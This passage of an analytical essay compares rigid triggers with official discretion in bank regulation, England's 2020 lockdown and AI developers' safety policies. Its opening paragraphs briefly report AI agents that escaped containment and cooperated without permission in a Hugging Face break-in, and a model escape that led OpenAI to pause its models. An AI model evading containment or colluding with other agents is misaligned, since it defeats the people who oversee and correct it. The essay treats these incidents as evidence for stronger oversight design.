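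OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August because of test results, and in September it stopped its most capable models after an escape with no reported damage. These decisions show that an institution can act on evidence that precedes harm. But both came within ten weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, when the company was under close public scrutiny, so they don't show that it would have acted without that incident. The clearest test is May 2026, before any public incident, when OpenAI did not act on such evidence.

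Learning from incidents prevents little harm when the first incident causes most of it. Suppose a developer would otherwise face ten similar break-ins, and its response to the first prevents 80% of the rest. It then suffers 2.8 break-ins on average instead of ten, and avoids 72% of the total harm. Now suppose that a single release of a pathogen accounts for 90% of all the harm. Learning from that release can prevent at most 80% of the remaining 10%, or 8% of the total. If institutions really do act only after incidents, that is a reason to bind them in advance where such harms are possible.

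A smaller incident can sometimes create pressure to act before a larger one happens. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and it is a leading indicator of a more serious loss of control because both could involve agents that evade containment and cooperate without permission. It is much weaker evidence of whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. The only warning of that danger before a catastrophe might be a capability test or a detected attempt at misuse.

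## Rules, discretion and political override

A capability test can reveal a risk before anyone misuses a model, but this helps only if the people in charge act on the result. They often have reasons not to, because a safeguard is immediately expensive and unpopular, while nobody can see the harm it prevents. One remedy is to make the safeguard automatic. Since 1991, American law has required regulators to act when a bank's capital falls too low, but Silicon Valley Bank's capital still looked strong the year before it collapsed in 2023. England left the decision to lock down in autumn 2020 to ministers, who imposed a national lockdown 45 days after their scientific advisers had told them to consider a shorter one.

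### Why people in charge override triggers

An official who closes restaurants will hear from their owners within days, but the people whose lives the closure saves don't know that it saved them. If the closure works well, critics can argue that there was never any danger. And when an official waits and is lucky, nobody asks what the risk was.

The cutoff from the section on false alarms shows how much this matters. An organisation should act when the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + w), where w is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. If an official expects to answer for only a share v of the avoidable harm, but for the whole cost of a false alarm, the official's own cutoff is

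1 / (1 + v · w)

With w = 9, the right cutoff for the public is a 10% probability. An official who expects to answer for half of the harm waits until the probability reaches 18%, and one who expects to answer for a fifth of it waits until 36%. Both can be honest and read the data correctly. If infections are growing, these officials also act later, because it takes time to become more certain.

### Four forms of override

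Those in charge can avoid applying a safeguard in four ways.

| Form | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the trigger | Leave the safeguard off although the indicator has crossed the threshold | Austin passed its red trigger on 21 December 2020 and declared the red stage two days later |
| Moving the trigger | Change the threshold, or what must happen when the indicator crosses it | Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026 |
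| Delaying the data | Postpone or obstruct the measurement | Houthi-controlled Yemen has no recent hunger assessment |
| Disputing the reading | Accept the rule but deny that the indicator has crossed the threshold | Israel objected to the use of arm measurements in Gaza |

Outsiders can easily see that officials have ignored a trigger if both the threshold and the readings are public. They can also see that someone has moved the threshold if the old version stays available. Delayed data are harder to notice, because a missing reading looks much like a month with nothing to report. A designer can address this by treating a missing reading as a crossed threshold, so that safeguards tighten if no valid measurement arrives by a set date. Whoever controls the measurement then has a reason to let it go ahead.

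Disputes are the hardest to judge, since the person who disputes a reading is sometimes right. The level display at Texas City, for example, was wrong. A dispute does the most damage when the safeguards stay off until it is settled. If the risk doubles every two weeks, it grows more than fourfold during a month of argument. A rule should therefore specify which safeguards apply until a dispute is settled.

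### Prompt corrective action

American bank regulators once had wide discretion. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined 72 cases in a 1991 report, *Bank Supervision*, and found that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37. Regulators preferred to cooperate with troubled banks, which often left the problems unsolved. When they took their most aggressive enforcement actions, the banks typically improved.

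Congress responded later that year with a law requiring prompt corrective action. Regulators must place every insured bank in one of five categories according to its capital, and treat the bank more strictly as it drops to lower categories. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter of the deposit insurer's enforcement manual, gives the current thresholds. The risk-based ratio in the table is total capital divided by risk-weighted assets. The leverage ratio is a narrower measure of capital, mostly shareholders' funds, divided by total assets with no risk weighting.

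| Category | Risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | No dividends, restricted growth, a plan to restore capital within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Also limits on executives' pay, and one or more further measures, such as a forced sale of shares |
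| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | Closure, generally within 90 days |

A bank falls into the last category when its tangible equity, roughly what its owners would have left without assets such as goodwill, is 2% of total assets or less. Two further risk-based ratios apply to the upper four categories. A bank has to meet every ratio to stay in the top two categories, so this is an "any one crossed" rule. For example, a bank with a risk-based ratio of 9% and a leverage ratio of 3.5% is undercapitalised.

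The first wave of bank failures under the law came after 2007. GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011) tracked the 569 banks that fell into the lowest three categories between January 2006 and September 2010.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the regulators' list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved with little or no loss to the insurance fund | 46 |
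| Recovered | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the deposit insurance fund money, although the law's main purpose was to prevent such losses. As a share of assets, the losses were similar to those at the 25 banks that failed without first falling into these categories. That comparison is weak evidence about the rule's effect, because the 25 may have failed for different reasons. The figures also leave out banks that raised capital early to stay above the thresholds, which regulators counted among the rule's benefits.

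GAO's main explanation is that capital is a lagging indicator. When a bank lends badly, borrowers first fall behind on payments, and the bank's capital falls only later, when it recognises the loss. Nearly half of the banks that failed after crossing the threshold had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. The closure threshold also leaves a small safety margin. A bank with recorded assets of $100 million and tangible equity of $2 million owes about $98 million. If the assets turn out to be worth $90 million, creditors and the insurance fund together lose $8 million, even if regulators close the bank on the day it crosses the threshold.

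The binding rule took effect late, and regulators often did not use their discretion to act earlier. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulatory watch list, for more than a year on average. In many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only days before the bank failed or crossed a capital threshold. GAO found that other indicators, including the quality of a bank's loans and its access to cash, were important predictors of failure. It recommended that regulators consider adding a trigger based on such indicators.

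### Silicon Valley Bank

They had added none by the time Silicon Valley Bank failed. The bank served technology start-ups, and its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank used the money to buy long-term bonds while interest rates were low, and it classified most of them as investments it would hold until they matured.

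Bonds lose value when interest rates rise. A bond that pays $100 in eight years is worth about $89 at an interest rate of 1.5% but only $73 at 4%, a loss of 18%. Accounting rules let a bank leave such a loss out of its capital if it intends to hold the bond to maturity. Silicon Valley Bank had $98 billion of these bonds at the end of 2021 and $15.5 billion of equity at the end of 2022. A 16% fall in the bonds' market value would have produced a loss as large as all of its equity without changing the ratios that trigger corrective action. GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures—Here's Our Roadmap for Improving Bank Oversight* (2025) accordingly found that the bank's capital measures were strong in 2022.

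On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. The next day, customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. By 10 March they had asked for another $100 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank. The law gives an undercapitalised bank 45 days to submit a plan, so the procedure would have been far too slow even if the capital ratios had started to fall on 8 March.

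Other indicators had moved much earlier. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198% from 2019 to 2021, compared with a median of 33% at 19 similar banks. Signature Bank, which failed two days later, had grown by 134%. A trigger on growth would have caught both more than a year in advance. Its false alarm rate can't be calculated from this comparison, which starts from two banks that failed and doesn't count the fast-growing ones that survived. By the end of 2022, more than 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the insured limit, which gave the holders of those deposits a reason to withdraw before others did.

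Supervisors also noticed the bank's problems and voiced concerns in August 2021, but they began no enforcement action for another year. At Signature, the insurer began its enforcement action the day before the bank failed. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". GAO attributed this partly to procedures that often gave examiners no measurable criteria for moving from a concern to an enforcement action. An examiner who wanted to escalate had to make the case against a bank reporting record earnings.

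Changes have been slow. In August 2023, the insurer revised its procedures to require examiners to consider escalating a concern that a bank has left uncorrected for a whole examination cycle. GAO pointed out that an examiner can comply by considering escalation and then doing nothing. GAO also asked Congress to write triggers other than capital into the law, but Congress had not acted by February 2026. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its own criteria.

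### England in autumn 2020

The British government had no published threshold that required it to impose a second lockdown. On 21 September 2020, SAGE, its scientific advisory group, advised ministers to consider a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections down. Ministers chose weaker measures, including a ban on gatherings of more than six people and a system of local tiers. England's second national lockdown began on 5 November, 45 days after SAGE's advice. In that time, infections would have risen more than fourfold if they doubled every three weeks, or about ninefold if they doubled every two.

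Britain's official inquiry judged this period more harshly than the first months of the pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* calls the repeated failings "inexcusable", because by autumn the government had better data, more testing and ample warning of a winter wave. According to Hello Rayo's *Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry found that a circuit breaker in late September or early October might have shortened the November lockdown or made it unnecessary. The inquiry also criticised the prime minister, Boris Johnson, for repeatedly changing his mind about tougher restrictions in September and October. In the text reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the inquiry accepts that ministers may reject scientific advice, but says they must clearly understand why they are doing so and what may follow.

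The claim about the circuit breaker concerns a lockdown that never took place, so the other UK nations' experience is useful evidence. Scotland used strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. Wales introduced a circuit breaker in October but had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations between August and December. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, attributed this to failed local restrictions and to relaxing too quickly afterwards. Northern Ireland also had a circuit breaker, and she linked its incoherent approach to a 25% rise in cases. A short lockdown therefore did not guarantee success, and a rule that started one automatically would also have needed a condition for ending it.

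Johnson's former adviser Dominic Cummings rejects the inquiry's account, the BBC reports, claiming that it rewrites history by hiding how wrong the scientists were in early 2020, when he says they advised against serious restrictions. He has a point about the spring. The BBC also reports that key advisers admitted to the inquiry that they had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, and that the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, said they had been wrong to think they could manage the wave with precise measures. A rule that bound ministers to scientific advice in early March 2020 might have delayed the first lockdown. By September, however, the advisers were recommending earlier action, and their past mistake gave ministers little reason to wait, because it had been to act too late.

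### Promises that AI developers can change

AI developers write most of their own thresholds, so they can also rewrite them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, but the February 2026 version removed that commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still defends the position behind the change, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he sets no threshold, since he names no finding that would lead the company to that conclusion.

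OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework keeps the company's thresholds but allows it to lower the requirements they trigger if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it. One argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on one model protect few people if attackers can use another that is just as capable. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met, and it gains from lowering its requirements. If two developers have such a clause, each could cite the other's release to justify lowering its own requirements.

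A developer that pauses alone loses business to its competitors, even if it believes pausing is right. Suppose two developers would each lose 1 by pausing, and one that continues alone takes business worth 3 from the other. Each developer that continues also imposes an expected harm of 2 on both. The table shows the result for one of them.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | −1 | −6 |
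| Developer continues | +1 | −4 |

The developer is better off continuing whatever the rival does. Both then end up at −4, although both would prefer −1. A penalty of more than 2 for continuing would make pausing the better choice in either column. A promise to pause if the rival pauses could also work, but only if each can see what the other is doing.

Both companies made this argument on 30 November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. At each threshold, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further.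 OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor a model's behaviour, with perplexity as one of the measures. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal sets neither a value for that threshold nor a test for passing it. Until it does, no one can show that a developer has breached the threshold.

In his essay, Amodei goes further and calls for legislation. He outlines five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes his view that only law can ensure widespread compliance. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports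 that the last principle would bar anyone from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

### A waiting period as a speed limit

The speed limit is the most concrete of these proposals. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company needs B days to build a model with the help of the previous one, and then must wait W days before using it to build the next, it can produce at most 365/(B + W) generations a year.

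| Days to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 28 | 13 | 8.7 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

At two generations a year, a 14-day wait hardly matters. If AI shortened the work on each generation to a week, a 90-day wait would still hold the pace below four generations a year. The rule therefore restricts developers most when progress is fastest. It also leaves less room for dispute, because nobody has to measure a capability or agree that it is dangerous. Developers can still evade it, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait and someone has to decide which models advance the frontier.

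Anthropic's rule also exempts safety work, and the company decides what counts. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, makes the same complaint about Anthropic's other announcement, a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Outsiders never saw the original start date, and Anthropic alone will judge when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. The blogger still believes some delay occurred, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

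The six-week delay is a significant setback by Amodei's account, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would halve a three-month lead. If capability doubles every four months, frontier models improve by about 27% in six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

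Critics disagree about whether such rules go too far or not far enough. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the argument of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that the regulator would become the single point of failure. He says Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who control it. He also expects established companies to write the rules and shut out smaller ones. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's standard of safety is "woefully inadequate", so persuading rivals to copy it would achieve little.

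### What outsiders can enforce

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, supports outside scrutiny across the industry. But it is voluntary, so a signatory that ignores it risks only its reputation.

California's SB 53 is narrower but binding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law thus lets a company move its threshold if it discloses and justifies the change. It doesn't require the threshold to be appropriate, so a company that promises little can comply easily.

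The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, require its developer to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined at most $1.5 billion, and might expect to lose more than that by giving up a major release. For such a company, the power to take the model off the market is the more serious threat.

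### Remedies and what they cost

Each remedy makes some forms of override harder and leaves others possible.

| Remedy | What it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on by default | Ignoring the trigger, delaying the data | The organisation pays for protection in quiet periods |
| Automatic escalation, with a public and reasoned override | Ignoring the trigger | Publicity can itself do harm |
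| Independent reader of the indicator | Delaying the data, disputing the reading | Access to secrets, and dependence on the reader |
| Thresholds fixed before the data arrive | Moving the trigger | The threshold can go out of date |
| Expiry dates for overrides | Letting a temporary exception become permanent | Repeated decisions, which can become routine |

Safeguards that are on by default reverse the burden of proof, because whoever wants to remove them has to produce the evidence. This is worthwhile if officials override often enough. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 in each period, danger is present in a share p of periods, and the safeguard then prevents a loss of L. A perfect trigger would switch it on only in dangerous periods, but officials override the trigger in a share o of them. Leaving the safeguard on permanently is cheaper if

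o > (1/p − 1) / (L − 1)

If danger is present 10% of the time and the loss is 20 times the burden of one period of protection, permanent protection is better than a trigger only if officials override the trigger in more than 47% of dangerous periods. If the loss is 100 times that burden, the threshold falls to 9%. Protection by default therefore suits rare catastrophes better than ordinary harms. It is also easier to defend when the safeguard is a light burden, like monitoring a model's use of tools, than when it involves closing schools.

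An automatic rule with a public override leaves the decision with those in charge but requires them to explain any override. American banking law already does this at its last stage, where regulators can postpone closing a critically undercapitalised bank only if the bank's main regulator and the deposit insurer both agree and document why another course would serve the law's purpose better. The UK inquiry similarly demanded that ministers be clear about why they reject advice. Having to explain raises v, the share of the harm for which an official expects to answer, because there will be a signed document if things go wrong. In the earlier example, raising v from a fifth to a half lowers the official's cutoff from 36% to 18%.

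If a regulator announces that a weak bank deserves stricter treatment but will not get it, depositors may rush to withdraw their money. A sealed explanation, which an auditor reads at once and the public reads a year later, would avoid most of this risk while keeping some of the pressure that publicity creates. A simpler option is to record disagreement inside the organisation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another American bank regulator, documents disagreements between examiners and their supervisors, and GAO found that it generally follows its escalation procedures. Such a record would have helped at OpenAI, where warnings from May 2026 reached some staff but not those who decided whether to continue.

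Independent assessment matters most when the organisation that pays for a safeguard also measures the risk. Bank regulators' remote monitoring relies largely on the banks' own quarterly reports, and AI developers test their own models. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access much like an employee's. In November METR used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff to estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An evaluator without such access could not have measured this. But an assessor without the power to escalate can only report what they find. The Federal Reserve's supervisors were independent of Silicon Valley Bank and correctly interpreted many of the warning signs before it failed.

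Fixing thresholds in advance works because nobody yet knows whom they will hurt. Once a model has been trained or a wave has begun, people can tell who would gain and who would lose from each proposed number. The shared limits OpenAI has proposed would be easier to agree on before the next model reaches the first of them, which is a reason to publish a provisional value soon and correct it later.

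An expiry date limits how long a mistaken override can last, and the growth rate shows how short it should be. If the risk doubles every T days and the organisation can tolerate growth by a factor g during an override, it should last at most

T · log₂(g) days

With a doubling time of 14 days and tolerated growth of 50%, the override should lapse after eight days unless someone renews it. Renewal should require new evidence so that it doesn't become a formality. An expiry date on the safeguard itself has the opposite effect, because protection ends if a divided committee fails to agree. The expiry date should therefore apply to the override, unless the safeguard is so restrictive that it needs regular consent.

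### The case for discretion

Fixed rules can fail when conditions change in ways their designers didn't foresee. The CDC's indicators meant something different after vaccination, and Austin's triggers became unsafe when its hospitals lost staff. Bank regulators told GAO that prompt corrective action was not designed for a decline as steep as the one in 2007 and 2008. Forcing one troubled bank to sell shares or shrink may be sensible, but if hundreds of banks cross the same threshold at once, forcing all of them to do so can depress prices and weaken the other banks.

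Rules also direct attention to whatever they measure. A supervisor who has to act on a capital ratio may treat a good ratio as permission to relax, as managers at Texas City did with their injury rate. Such a supervisor would miss banks like the 25 that failed without ever being undercapitalised. In GAO's survey, 23 of 29 experts wanted to modify the American rule, though they warned that success would depend on the details and that an additional trigger might be hard to implement.

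None of this favours the kind of discretion that failed in the United States before 1991 and in England in 2020, when those in charge could wait without having to decide anything. Discretion is safer when officials may tighten safeguards on their own judgement but need a stated reason and a second signature to relax them. American regulators have a limited power of this kind. They can move a bank down one category for unsafe practices even if its capital ratios are good, but not into the critical category.

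Procedure can also slow the use of that discretionary power. A bank normally has 14 days to answer the notice and can ask for a hearing, which may begin 30 days after that. The final decision can take another 60 days once the record is closed. These steps protect banks from arbitrary treatment and do little harm when a bank is declining slowly. When a danger can develop in days, the regulator needs to be able to impose the restriction first and hold the hearing afterwards.

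One-way discretion also requires agreement on which direction is cautious. The stricter level is usually the cautious choice for a lockdown or the release of an AI model, but once a crisis has begun, the cautious choice for the countercyclical capital buffer is to release it. A regulator who has to collect signatures first may release it too late.
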